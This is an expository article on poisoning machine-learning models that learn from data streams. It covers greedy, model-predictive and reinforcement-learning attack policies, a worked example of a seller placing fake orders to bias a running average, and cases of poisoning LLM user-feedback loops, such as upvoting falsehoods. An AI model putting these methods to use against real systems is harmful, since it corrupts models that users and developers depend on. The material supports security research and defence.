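# Poisoning a data stream without seeing its future: model predictive control and learned attack policies

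## The attacker, the stream and the ways to choose a perturbation

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model serves the attacker's aims, for example by making more mistakes or favouring one company's products. Most research on poisoning assumes a fixed dataset collected before training began. But many models in use keep learning from a stream, meaning training data that arrive one item or one batch at a time, and an attacker who tampers with a stream must choose each change before the next item arrives. One way to choose the changes is model predictive control, a standard method in control engineering for this kind of problem, which plans some steps ahead and replans after every step. The other main approach is to train an attack policy beforehand by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in simulation.

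An online shop might use a recommender, a program that decides which products each visitor sees, and update it every night on that day's clicks and purchases. Each day's records are then one item of the stream. A seller who wants the recommender to promote their kettles cannot access the shop's servers, but can use fake accounts to click and buy. Zhang and Zhu (2019) chose product recommendation as an example in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* because user activity reaches the learner from outside, where an attacker can manipulate it more easily than a training set on a company's internal machines.

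### What the attacker knows, does and pays

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, a later version of the same work, describe three parties. The environment produces a clean item $z_t$ at each step $t$, drawn independently from a distribution $P$ that never changes. The victim is the model that learns from the stream. It has parameters $\theta_t$ and updates them by

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t),$$

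where $a_t$ is the item it receives. A typical $f$ is one step of gradient descent, $f(\theta, a) = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta, a)$, with a loss $\ell$ and a step size $\eta$. The attacker sits between the two. Without an attack, $a_t = z_t$.

The attacker knows the update rule $f$, the victim's current parameters $\theta_t$, every clean item up to and including $z_t$, and possibly a sample of items from before the attack. The attacker does not know $P$ and has not seen $z_{t+1}$ or anything after it. The attacker's only action is to change $z_t$ into another item $a_t$ before the victim learns from it. Once the victim has updated, the attacker cannot change $a_t$.

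Assuming a fixed $P$ is a convenient simplification. For a shop that updates nightly, a hundred steps take more than three months, and what people buy changes with the season over that time.

Two things cost the attacker. The nefarious cost $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the victim's model is from what the attacker wants. Zhang and Zhu list three versions of it: the distance to a target model of the attacker's choosing, the closeness to the correct model (for an attacker who only wants to spoil things), and the loss on a few special inputs that should trigger a hidden behaviour. The perturbation cost $g_{\text{per}}$ is the price of changing $z_t$ into $a_t$, often just the distance between the two. For the kettle seller it would stand for the expense of fake orders and the risk of getting caught. A weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate, and the running cost at step $t$ is

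$$g_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_{t+1}) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t).$$

The attacker wants to minimize the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t g_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the cost $g_t$ at later steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, a cost a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of the same cost now, so the attacker has reason to plan ahead.

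### Why the cost has to count the next model

The running cost above uses $\theta_{t+1}$ rather than $\theta_t$ because, as Zhang and Zhu explain, $\theta_t is already fixed by the time the attacker sees $z_t$, and the perturbation can affect only the result of the next update. If the cost used $\theta_t$ instead, any perturbation would increase the current step's cost without any benefit within that step. An attacker who looked only at that step would therefore always choose $a_t = z_t$, which is no attack at all. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) makes the same observation and therefore includes the next training step in the greedy attacker's objective.

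The choice between counting $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ in the cost hardly matters over an endless stream. Counting $\theta_{t+1}$ with weight $\lambda$ is the same as counting $\theta_t$ with weight $\lambda/\gamma$, by a shift of the index, apart from a constant for the starting model that no attack can change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights differ by about 1%. The choice matters more for an attacker who plans only $h$ steps. If the cost counts $\theta_t$, the last action affects only a model that the plan doesn't count, so only $h-1$ of the planned actions are useful, and none are when $h = 1$.

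The 2020 paper is inconsistent about which model the running cost refers to. Its general formula and its cost for logistic regression use $\theta_t$, while its cost for clustering uses the updated model. The greedy attack minimises the current step's running cost, so under a literal reading of the logistic regression formula, it would leave the data unchanged. The experiments' code may well have done something more sensible, but readers comparing greedy results across papers should check which model the cost refers to.

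### A decision process with one missing ingredient

Zhang and colleagues formulate the attack as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, because the effect of an update depends on the current model $\theta_t$ and the penalty for a perturbation depends on the clean item $z_t$. After the attacker chooses the action $a_t$, the function $f$ determines the next model $\theta_{t+1}$ exactly. The next clean item $z_{t+1}$ is drawn at random from $P$, and the attacker cannot influence it.

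An attack policy $\phi$ is a fixed rule that maps the state to a perturbed item, $a_t = \phi(\theta_t, z_t)$. If $V^*(\theta, z)$ denotes the lowest expected discounted cost from a given state onwards, the standard recursion for such problems reads

$$V^*(\theta, z) = \min_a \Big[\, g_{\text{per}}(z,a) + \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(f(\theta,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim P}\, V^*\big(f(\theta,a), z'\big) \Big].$$

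The attacker can compute the first two terms in the bracket. The third is an average over the next clean item, with probabilities given by $P$, and the $V^*$ inside it contains further averages over all later items. An attacker who does not know $P$ cannot compute these averages, and so cannot solve the problem exactly.

The attacker does have a growing collection of clean items. Zhang and colleagues replace $P$ with an estimate $\hat P_t$, which treats every item seen so far as equally likely to come next, and solve the resulting surrogate problem as well as they can. The attacker needs past items only to estimate $P$, because the current state already contains everything else that matters. Margiotta and colleagues point out that even if the attacker knew $P$, exact solutions would exist only for simple cases, and realistic ones would need approximation.

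### Three degrees of foresight

In classic data poisoning, the attacker sees the complete dataset and alters it once, and the victim then trains on the result. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) call this a static attacker and contrast it with a dynamic one, who watches the model learn and adjusts the attack in response.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) moved to a stream but let the attacker know all of it in advance, including the order. The victim is a two-class linear classifier that takes one gradient step per item. The attacker may change at most $K$ of the $T$ items, in any way that keeps them within set bounds, and this cap replaces the perturbation cost. In the paper's semi-online setting, the attacker's objective depends only on the final classifier, as when a company trains on a stream and then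 ships the result. In the fully-online setting, the objective adds up over every classifier along the way, as with a stock-price predictor that keeps adapting.

Their method depends on foresight at a definite point. To find out how a change to item $a_i$ affects the attacker's objective $F$ at a later step $t$, they multiply through all the updates in between:

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta_t)}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial F(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_t}\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \theta_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial a_i}.$$

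Each middle factor depends on the item the victim receives at that later step, so an attacker who has not seen those items cannot compute the factors. If the attacker knows the whole stream, the sequential problem becomes one large offline optimisation, as Margiotta and colleagues note.

The attacker must still choose which $K$ positions to alter, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three search schemes: altering whichever item currently has the steepest gradient, altering the best run of $K$ consecutive items, and making some of the changes at the start and spreading the rest evenly over the stream. They used streams of 400 items from four datasets, with victims that scored above 90% on clean data. The first two schemes did best in the semi-online setting, and the third did best overall in the fully-online setting. The best of the three beat both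 label flipping and an attack that ignored the order of the data.

When the victim's step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, and only the final classifier counted, the first two schemes placed their changes near the end of the stream. When every classifier counted, the changes mostly moved towards the beginning, although the steepest-gradient scheme spread them out more on the two image datasets. When the step size shrank fast, the changes came at the beginning under both goals, and the attacks did the most damage. Wang and Chaudhuri attribute this to the first few items deciding nearly everything when the step size shrinks fast. An attacker without foresight can still strike early, but can't time a strike just before the end without knowing when the stream will end.

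In the setting of Zhang and colleagues the future is unknown. They keep the known-future attacker only as a yardstick.

### Ways to choose the perturbation

A greedy attack picks the $a_t$ that minimises the running cost over the next update and ignores everything later. In the formulation above, it needs no estimate of the stream, because $\theta_{t+1}$ depends only on $\theta_t$ and $a_t$. It undervalues lasting changes to the model, because it counts their benefit for one step even if they would last a hundred.

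Margiotta and colleagues use a corrected version of the greedy attack, the weighted greedy attack, which multiplies the next step's nefarious cost by a factor that accounts for later steps. The attacker tunes this factor by simulating attacks on past data.

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, plans over a horizon of $h$ steps. At step $t$ the attacker samples a future from $\hat P_t$, finds the sequence $a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}$ that minimizes discounted cost on that future, and carries out only $a_t$. When the real $z_{t+1}$ arrives, the attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one. With $h = 1$ this is the greedy attack.

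With a learned attack policy, the attacker does most of the computation before the attack. The attacker simulates the victim on the estimated stream and trains a rule $\phi$ by reinforcement learning, then evaluates $\phi(\theta_t, z_t)$ at each step, which takes almost no time. Zhang and Zhu note that the attacker only has to be able to run the victim and observe the result, and does not need a formula for $f$.

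The clairvoyant attack is an idealised attack that knows the actual future items and optimises against them. Nobody could carry it out on a live stream, but its cost is a lower bound for the other attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because even an attacker who knew $P$ perfectly would not know which items would come next. Part of the gap between a realistic attack and the clairvoyant one would therefore remain however well the attacker estimated $P$.

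### Who could stand between the data and the model

Few outsiders can read a victim's parameters and edit every item it receives, but many can contribute to a stream. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in language models, reports that its autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that it trains on which suggestions users accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop for the company's coding agent, in which user responses become reward signals and a new version can go out as often as every five hours. At that pace, a hundred updates take about three weeks. The company also tests each new version and deploys it only if the results are good, a check that $f$ in the threat model lacks.

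Chatbots also learn from their users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how "Love" reactions from people using the Meta AI chatbot train a reward model, a second model whose scores steer the chatbot's training. This reward model is combined with two others, for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models of user signals turned out to be too easy to game for direct training. For instance, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used these models only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, so users still have some influence, but less directly.

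In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what one ordinary user can do with prompts and votes. The user asks the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood whenever it comes up. The user cannot write the model's replies, so the coin flip is a way to get the model to produce the falsehood some of the time. Hundreds of these interactions were enough to make a model with 7 billion parameters assert invented facts in other contexts, with little effect on its general abilities. This was a laboratory demonstration on simulated feedback logs, and the attacker did not plan over time. One training example in ten was poisoned in the main set-up, whereas a user who sent Cursor's autocomplete a thousand requests a day would supply one example in 400,000. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters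 more than their share, but it is unclear how far that applies to loops that average over very large batches.

Attackers can also inject data through social networks. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a business that adds fake likes, shares and comments to a recommender's training data to reach particular users.

In all these positions the attacker has less power than Zhang and colleagues assume. Bose and colleagues model part of this difference by giving the attacker only a small fixed probability of controlling each item, as if a small fraction of the people giving feedback were hostile. *Learning to Attack* (2026) instead limits what the attacker knows. Its victim is a bandit learner, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward of the option it picked. The attacker can slightly change the descriptions of the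 options, up to a total limit, and can see which option the learner picks, but not the rewards or the learner's parameters.

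## A running average attacked with different planning horizons

For most victims, only simulation can show how much an attacker gains by planning ahead. A running average is simple enough to work out by hand. The model is a single number $\theta$, and each item $a$ pulls it a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards itself:

$$\theta' = (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\, a.$$

Suppose the online shop tracks how many more kettles it sells per day than usual, and uses this average to decide how prominently to show them. In an ordinary period the clean items $z$ scatter around a mean of 0. A seller wants the shop to believe in 30 extra sales a day, so the target is $\theta^\dagger = 30$, and the perturbation $u = a - z$ is the number of fake orders the seller places that day. The cost of each step is

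$$\lambda(\theta' - \theta^\dagger)^2 + u^2.$$

The example below uses $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values Zhang and colleagues chose for a synthetic test on a clustering victim. With $\lambda = 10$, being one sale short of the target counts against the seller as much as about three fake orders. The results scale with $\theta^\dagger$, so they hold for any target.

Some intrusion detectors keep a running average of normal network traffic and raise an alarm when something is too far from it. Kloft and Laskov (2010) study these detectors in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, and one of their update rules is the one above with $\eta = 1/n$ for a memory of $n$ items. Bose and colleagues use the same victim for their mean-estimation case, with optional random noise added to each update as a defence.

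### What the greedy attacker does

Without a push, today's update would bring the average to $m = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$. A push $u$ brings it to $m + \eta u$ instead. The greedy attacker chooses $u$ to minimise $\lambda(m + \eta u - \theta^\dagger)^2 + u^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = \frac{\lambda\eta\,(\theta^\dagger - m)}{1 + \lambda\eta^2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad u = \lambda\eta\,(\theta^\dagger - \theta').$$

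With these numbers $\lambda\eta = 0.1$, so each push is only about a tenth of the remaining distance to the target.

The steady state follows from the second form. If the average stays put and the clean items average 0, then $\theta = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta u$, which means $\theta = u$. To hold the average 25 above its natural level, the seller has to add 25 fake orders every day for as long as the attack lasts. Putting $\theta = u$ into the greedy rule gives

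$$\theta = \frac{\lambda\eta}{1+\lambda\eta}\,\theta^\dagger \approx 0.091\,\theta^\dagger.$$

The greedy seller starts with 3 fake orders a day and ends up with a running average of 2.7. The cost per step falls from $10\,\theta^{\dagger 2}$ without an attack to about $8.3\,\theta^{\dagger 2}$, a poor result for someone who cares ten times as much about the model as about the orders. One fake order raises the average by only 0.01 after the next update, and the greedy attacker ignores the order's later effects.

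### Planning $h$ steps ahead

An attacker who plans $h$ steps can solve the plan backwards from its end. Suppose $k$ steps remain, including the current one. The cost from here on, written in terms of the next model $\theta'$, has the form

$$u^2 + M_k\,\theta'^2 - 2 b_k\,\theta' + \text{constant}.$$

With one step left, this is just the ordinary step cost, so $M_1 = \lambda$ and $b_1 = \lambda\theta^\dagger$. For any $k$, the best push is

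$$u = \frac{\eta\,(b_k - M_k m)}{1+\eta^2 M_k}.$$

Substituting this push back leaves a cost of $(M_k m^2 - 2b_k m)/(1+\eta^2 M_k)$ plus a constant. To go one step further back, set the future clean item to its mean of 0, so that $m$ is $(1-\eta)$ times the previous model. Then discount by $\gamma$ and add that earlier step's own nefarious cost. The result is

$$M_{k+1} = \lambda + \frac{\gamma(1-\eta)^2 M_k}{1+\eta^2M_k}, \qquad b_{k+1} = \lambda\theta^\dagger + \frac{\gamma(1-\eta)\, b_k}{1+\eta^2M_k}.$$

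The first of these is a one-dimensional version of the Riccati equation, the standard tool for control problems with linear dynamics and squared costs. Because MPC replans at every step, the push always uses $M_h$ and $b_h$. The steady state is therefore

$$\theta = \frac{\eta\, b_h}{1+\eta M_h}.$$

For $h = 2$ the recursion gives $M_2 \approx 19.7$ and $b_2 \approx 19.8\,\theta^\dagger$, and the average settles 16.5% of the way to the target, nearly twice as far as with one step of planning. As $h$ grows, $M_h$ approaches 204 and $b_h$ approaches $253\,\theta^\dagger$.

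In the table, the attack starts at $\theta = 0$ and every clean item is 0. Pushes are in units of $\theta^\dagger$ and costs per step are in units of $\theta^{\dagger 2}$. The last column gives the total discounted cost over an endless attack, as a share of the attacker's cost of doing nothing.

| Horizon $h$ | First push | Steady state (share of the way to $\theta^\dagger$) | Steady cost per step | Total discounted cost |
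|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 1 (greedy) | 0.10 | 9.1% | 8.3 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 33% | 4.7 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 48% | 2.9 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 63% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 40 | 2.1 | 75% | 1.2 | 38% |
| 80 | 2.4 | 82% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 83% | 1.0 | 37% |

With an unlimited horizon, the seller places about 74 fake orders on the first day, far more than the 30 extra sales the seller wants the shop to believe in. The number then falls towards 25 a day. The seller starts with so many because the average begins far from the target, and each day it stays there counts heavily against the seller. The average takes about 23 days to get halfway to its steady state.

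Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern of high early costs in their clustering test. Their greedy attack cut the total cost by 7%, and a planner with $h = 100$ cut it by 65%, compared with 9% and 63% for the running average. These figures are close partly by chance, since the victim in the clustering test tracked two cluster centres and started from a different place.

### Why the useful horizon follows the victim's memory

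One extra unit of push raises the average by $\eta$ after the next update, by $\eta(1-\eta)$ one step later, by $\eta(1-\eta)^2$ after that, and so on as the victim forgets. The attacker also discounts each later step by another factor of $\gamma$. In the best plan, the price of the last unit of push equals its discounted benefit over the steps the plan covers:

$$u_t = \lambda\eta \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \big(\gamma(1-\eta)\big)^j\,(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{t+1+j}).$$

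The greedy rule is the first term of this sum. Each further term carries a weight 0.9801 times the one before, and over an unlimited horizon the weights add up to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50.$$

The denominator equals $(1-\gamma) + \gamma\eta$, where the first term comes from the attacker's discounting and the second from the victim's forgetting. A victim with $\eta = 0.01$ has a memory of about $1/\eta = 100$ steps. Because the two terms are almost equal here, discounting roughly halves the number of future steps that matter.

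A horizon of 1 covers 2% of the total weight, a horizon of 20 covers 33%, and one of 80 covers 80%. The steady state rises faster than these shares because the returns diminish. As the average nears the target, there is less left to gain, while the penalty for pushing grows with the square of the push. If the gap stayed constant throughout the plan, the 20-step sum would imply a steady state of 62%. The actual figure is 63% because the planned pushes shrink towards the end of the horizon, when little time remains to benefit from them. The planned average then slips back, which makes pushing now a little more valuable.

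The same formulas apply to other victims. With $\eta = 0.1$, a memory of about ten steps, the greedy attack reaches 50% of the way to the target and an unlimited horizon reaches 90%. Ten steps of planning cover 68% of the weight. With $\eta = 0.001$, the greedy attack gets only 1% of the way and an unlimited horizon only 48%, because the attacker's discount now covers far fewer steps than the victim's memory. Heavier discounting has a similar effect on the original victim. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an attacker with an unlimited horizon would also stop at 48%.

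In simulations of such attacks, whether a planning horizon is long enough depends on how long the victim's memory lasts. A horizon of 20 steps is ample if that memory lasts ten steps but short if it lasts a hundred.

### Replacing the future with a single factor

The sum also explains how a greedy attack can do much better with one change. At the steady state the gap $\theta^\dagger - \theta$ is constant, so an unlimited sum equals the gap times $1/(1-\gamma(1-\eta))$. A weighted greedy attack with this factor, about 50, therefore has the same steady state as the unlimited plan:

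$$\theta = \frac{\lambda\eta/(1-\gamma(1-\eta))}{1+\lambda\eta/(1-\gamma(1-\eta))}\,\theta^\dagger \approx \frac{5.03}{6.03}\,\theta^\dagger \approx 0.83\,\theta^\dagger.$$

Margiotta and colleagues derived their factor in the same way for a victim that fits a linear regression to large batches, by requiring the weighted greedy attack to have the optimal steady state. They obtained $D/(\sigma^2\eta)$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ their variance. This is the number of steps over which their victim forgets, so it corresponds to $1/\eta$ for the running average. Their optimal steady state is $1/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the weight on perturbation relative to the nefarious cost. The running average has the same steady state in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Its factor then becomes $1/\eta = 100$, and with $C = 1/\lambda = 0.1$ its steady state becomes 91%.

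The weighted greedy attack reaches the right steady state but pushes too hard at the start, by about $4.8\,\theta^\dagger$ where the optimal plan uses $2.5\,\theta^\dagger$. For the seller, that means 144 fake orders on the first day instead of 74. The factor of 50 is correct only if the gap stays constant, but at the start, later pushes are about to shrink it. The attacker therefore spends effort early on progress that those pushes would have made with less effort. The average gets halfway to its steady state in 12 days instead of 23, but the total discounted cost is 12% above the optimum.

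Margiotta and colleagues assume that steady-state costs dominate the total, so the start of the attack hardly matters. This assumption fails for the running average at $\gamma = 0.99$. An attack that began in its steady state would have a total cost of about $97\,\theta^{\dagger 2}$, while the optimal attack from $\theta = 0$ has a total cost of about $371\,\theta^{\dagger 2}$, so most of the cost comes from reaching the steady state.

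An attacker who tuned the factor on simulated attacks from $\theta = 0$ would choose about 30. The average would then settle at only 75%, but the total cost would be just 1.3% above the optimum, compared with 14% for plain MPC with $h = 20$. So for a victim this simple, tuning one number can work better than planning twenty steps ahead, which makes the experiments with weighted greedy attacks on larger models less surprising.

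The 20-step planner is also easy to fix. Plain MPC plans as if nothing after step $h$ mattered. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (Breiten and Pfeiffer, 2018) adds a terminal cost to represent everything after the plan ends. This cost is derived from the Lagrange multiplier of the static problem, which is roughly the value of a small change at the best resting point. For a class of problems with linear dynamics and squared costs, the paper proves that the resulting control approaches the exact solution exponentially fast as the horizon grows.

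For the running average, the seller can value each unit of $\theta$ at the end of the plan at what it would still be worth at the 83% steady state. The 20-step planner then opens with a push of $2.0\,\theta^\dagger$, settles at exactly 83%, and finishes 1.3% above the optimum instead of 14%. Most of the loss from planning over a short horizon therefore comes from giving no value to what happens after the plan ends.

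The weighted greedy attack can be seen as the extreme case, with one planned step and a crude estimate of what follows. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2023) derives a performance bound that in many cases is best with a horizon of either 1 or infinity, depending on how errors in the model compare with errors in the value assigned to the state where the plan ends.

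### A victim that caps the push

Everything so far depends on larger pushes carrying a larger penalty. Kloft and Laskov study an attacker who faces a hard limit instead. To make an intrusion detector accept a particular malicious input, the attacker sends crafted traffic that tries to move the average towards that input. The detector will flag any crafted point that lies more than a radius $r$ from the current average, but all pushes within that radius carry the same penalty.

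The greedy attack is then optimal over the whole sequence. The attacker places every point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious input. Because the accepted region moves with the average, a full push at one step doesn't limit the push at the next, so planning ahead gives no advantage.

With a fixed memory of $n$ items, $i$ such points move the average by $i/n$ radii. If the detector keeps every item, each new point moves the average less than the one before, and $i$ points move it by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. For $n = 100$, dragging the average by three radii takes 300 points in the first case and at least 1,900 in the second. Kloft and Laskov call the second detector an "infinite horizon" learner, but the horizon is the detector's memory, not the attacker's planning. A long memory protects the detector but makes it slow to follow real changes in traffic.

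Results on greedy attacks should be read differently depending on whether large changes to the data are penalized or capped. The kettle seller's greedy attack fails because it makes a small change when a larger one would help more later. Under a cap, an attacker who always makes the largest allowed change can't fail this way.

### Only the mean of the future data matters

The recursion above set every future clean item to 0. Real sales go up and down, so this looks like a shortcut, but for the running average it gives the exact optimum. If the attacker expects a particular future item $z$, the recursion for $b$ becomes

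$$b_{k+1} = \lambda\theta^\dagger + \frac{\gamma(1-\eta)\,(b_k - \eta M_k z)}{1+\eta^2 M_k},$$

while the recursion for $M$ stays the same. Future items enter the push only through $b$, and only linearly. Averaging the push over all possible futures therefore gives the same answer as planning on the average future. The spread of $P$, its shape and its outliers make no difference to what the attacker should do.

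With an unlimited horizon, a clean item $j$ steps ahead changes today's push by about $-0.02 \times 0.96^j$ times its value. If the seller knew that tomorrow would bring 10 extra genuine sales, it should place 0.19 fewer fake orders today. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version for systems with linear dynamics and squared costs. When the disturbances are independent with mean zero and the controller can't predict them, the best action is a fixed linear function of the current state. Each disturbance that the controller can predict exactly adds one more linear term, and the benefit of each additional prediction shrinks exponentially. The poisoning attacker has one such prediction, today's clean item.

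Linearity also makes it safe to plan on a single sampled future, as Zhang and colleagues do. They could have averaged over several, but found that one was enough in their experiments. For the running average, sampling adds noise to each push but no bias. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders, while the seller's push settles at 25. Because the seller draws a new sample every day, the errors mostly cancel, and they raise the total cost by less than 0.02%. A clairvoyant attack would lower the cost by only the same small amount compared with planning on the mean. The victims in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are not linear, so linearity explains their finding only in part.

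A wrong mean introduces only a small bias. Suppose the seller believes that genuine sales will run 5 a day above usual from now on, but they actually stay at the usual level. With a standard deviation of 10, an error of 5 is typical after observing only four days. The seller expects genuine sales to help raise the average, and so pushes too little. With an unlimited planning horizon and a plan revised every day, the average settles at 24.2 instead of 25.0, a shift of about 0.08 on the scale where the target is 3 and the error is 0.5. The total discounted cost rises by about 0.2%.

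Most of the effect here comes from replanning daily. A seller with the same wrong belief who calculated the long-run number of fake orders once and never checked the average again would place about 20.9 a day, and the average would settle at 20.9. The seller who replans sees each day that the average is lower than expected and places more fake orders, without correcting the belief about sales. Seeing the victim's current model partly makes up for a poor estimate of the stream, which matters because attackers usually start with one.

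The result about the mean depends on clean items being added to the model. In a linear regression, the input also multiplies the model's parameters, so an unusual item changes how strongly the victim responds to both the data and the attack. Margiotta and colleagues find that the average steady state under their greedy attack then depends on the variance of the inputs and, with small batches, on their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. An attacker who knew only the mean of such a stream could not choose the best push.

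## Re-planning and a learned policy tested on logistic regression and clustering

An attacker can work out the best attack on a running average by hand, because the update is linear and both costs are quadratic. Few victims have this structure. Zhang and colleagues attacked two with nonlinear updates, a logistic regression classifier and a clustering algorithm. They tested an MPC planner and a learned policy against both victims, on eleven data streams in total, and compared the results with the greedy and clairvoyant attacks. The study has two versions from 2019 and a conference version from 2020, which differ in a few details that affect how to read the results.

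### How one altered item moves each victim

The classifier is logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes. An item consists of a list of numbers $x$, its features, and a label $y$ that is either $-1$ or $+1$. The model is a list of weights $\theta$ of the same length, and it predicts the class from the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The attacker changes the features from $x$ to $x'$ and leaves the label alone. The victim then takes one gradient step:

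$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\frac{y\,x'}{1+\exp(y\,\theta^\top x')}.$$

The factor $1/(1+\exp(y\,\theta^\top x'))$ is the probability the victim assigned to the wrong label, so an item it already classifies correctly with high confidence barely changes the victim's parameters. Features and label enter the formula only as the product $y\,x'$, so an attacker who can change only the features can still imitate a false label by reversing the sign of every feature.

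The attacker wants the weights to point in the direction of a target $\theta^\dagger$, and pays

$$\|x'-x\|^2 - \lambda\cos(\theta,\theta^\dagger)$$

at each step. The cosine is 1 if the two directions agree and $-1$ if they are opposite, so a successful attack has a negative cost.

If the attacker sends an item with $y\,x' = c\,v$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $c$ is the strength of the push, the weights move along $v$ by $\eta c/(1+\exp(c\,\theta^\top v))$. If the weights currently point away from $v$, a larger $c$ always moves them further, so a large enough change can reverse them. If they already lean towards $v$, the movement peaks at about $0.28\,\eta/(\theta^\top v)$ as $c$ grows and then shrinks, because the victim classifies a more extreme item with more confidence.

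The clustering victim uses soft k-means, which summarises the stream by $k$ centres. Each new item $a$ pulls every centre towards itself, in proportion to a share $r_j$:

$$\theta'^{(j)} = \theta^{(j)} + \eta\, r_j\,(a-\theta^{(j)}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\exp(-\|a-\theta^{(j)}\|^2)}{\sum_i \exp(-\|a-\theta^{(i)}\|^2)}.$$

The shares add up to 1, and the nearest centre usually gets almost all of it, so each centre is close to a running average of the items near it. The victim stops being linear when an item lies between two centres, because a small change to the item then determines which centre moves. The attacker has a target for each centre, and its loss is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared distances from the centres to their targets, plus the squared change to the item.

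### One round of planning

Zhang and colleagues call their planner NLP, for nonlinear programming, which means minimising a curved function of many variables under constraints. (It has nothing to do with natural language processing.) In each round of this MPC attack, the attacker samples $h$ items from $\hat P_t$, the record of past items, plans against them and carries out only the first action. The planning problem is

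$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}} \; \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+h-1} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, g_\tau \qquad\text{with}\qquad \theta_{\tau+1} = f(\theta_\tau, a_\tau).$$

The paper's formula draws all $h$ items, including the current one, from $\hat P_t$. Since the attacker has already seen $z_t$, the sensible reading is that only the later items are sampled.

The solver is IPOPT, a widely used program for problems of this type. It starts from a guess and improves it using slopes and curvatures, so this attack needs $f$ to be a differentiable formula. It stops at a plan that no small change would improve, though a very different plan might be better. With 30 features and $h = 80$, the attacker must choose 2,400 numbers in every round.

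The planner looks only $h$ steps ahead and searches for a fixed sequence of actions on one sampled future, whereas the exact solution would be a rule that reacts to each item as it arrives. Treating the sampled future as certain does no harm for the running average, because only the mean of the future items matters. In logistic regression, a future item also determines how strongly the victim responds to it, so the sample could mislead the attacker more. Re-planning limits the damage because the attacker carries out only the first action of each plan and draws a new sample in the next round.

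### Training a policy before the attack

The second attack uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method that *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced for simulated robots. Older methods estimated a value for every possible action and chose the best, which works if there are few actions. But a perturbed item can be any list of numbers. Even with only three possible changes to each of 30 features, the attacker would have $3^{30}$ possible actions, about 200 trillion.

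DDPG trains two neural networks together. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted cost of sending item $a$ in state $s = (\theta, z)$ and following the current policy from then on. The actor $\mu(s)$ is the attack policy itself and outputs a perturbed item. After each simulated step the attacker knows the old state, the action, its cost $g$ and the new state $s'$, and nudges the critic's estimate towards

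$$g + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \mu(s')\big).$$

The slope of $Q$ with respect to $a$ then shows in which direction a slightly different item would have cost less, and the actor's parameters move so that its output shifts that way. (Lillicrap and colleagues maximise a reward; an attacker can use the negative of the cost.)

The critic learns from targets that contain its own estimates, so its errors can compound. Lillicrap and colleagues compute the targets from slowly changing copies of both networks. Without the copies, training went very badly on many of their tasks. They also store past steps in a buffer and train on random draws from it, because consecutive steps are too similar. They add random noise to the actor's output so that training tries actions the current policy wouldn't choose. This noise tends to keep its direction for a while, which suits physical objects with inertia and would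 also suit a victim that learns slowly. At $\eta = 0.01$, pushes in random directions cancel out before they move the model much, and the critic would learn little from them.

Neither update contains a derivative of $f$, so the attacker can run the victim's update as a black box. But the attacker must still see the victim's parameters $\theta$, because they are part of the state that the policy needs at every step of the attack. In the largest clustering problem, the actor takes 90 numbers as input, 30 coordinates for each of two centres and one item. Nobody could build an actor that takes in the whole state of a language model with billions of parameters. The study also doesn't test the black-box advantage, since the simulator that trained the policy ran the victim's true update rule.

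Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated stream drawn from 1,000 items that the attacker had recorded before the attack, then used it without retraining. The planner started with the same 1,000 items but could add new ones as they arrived.

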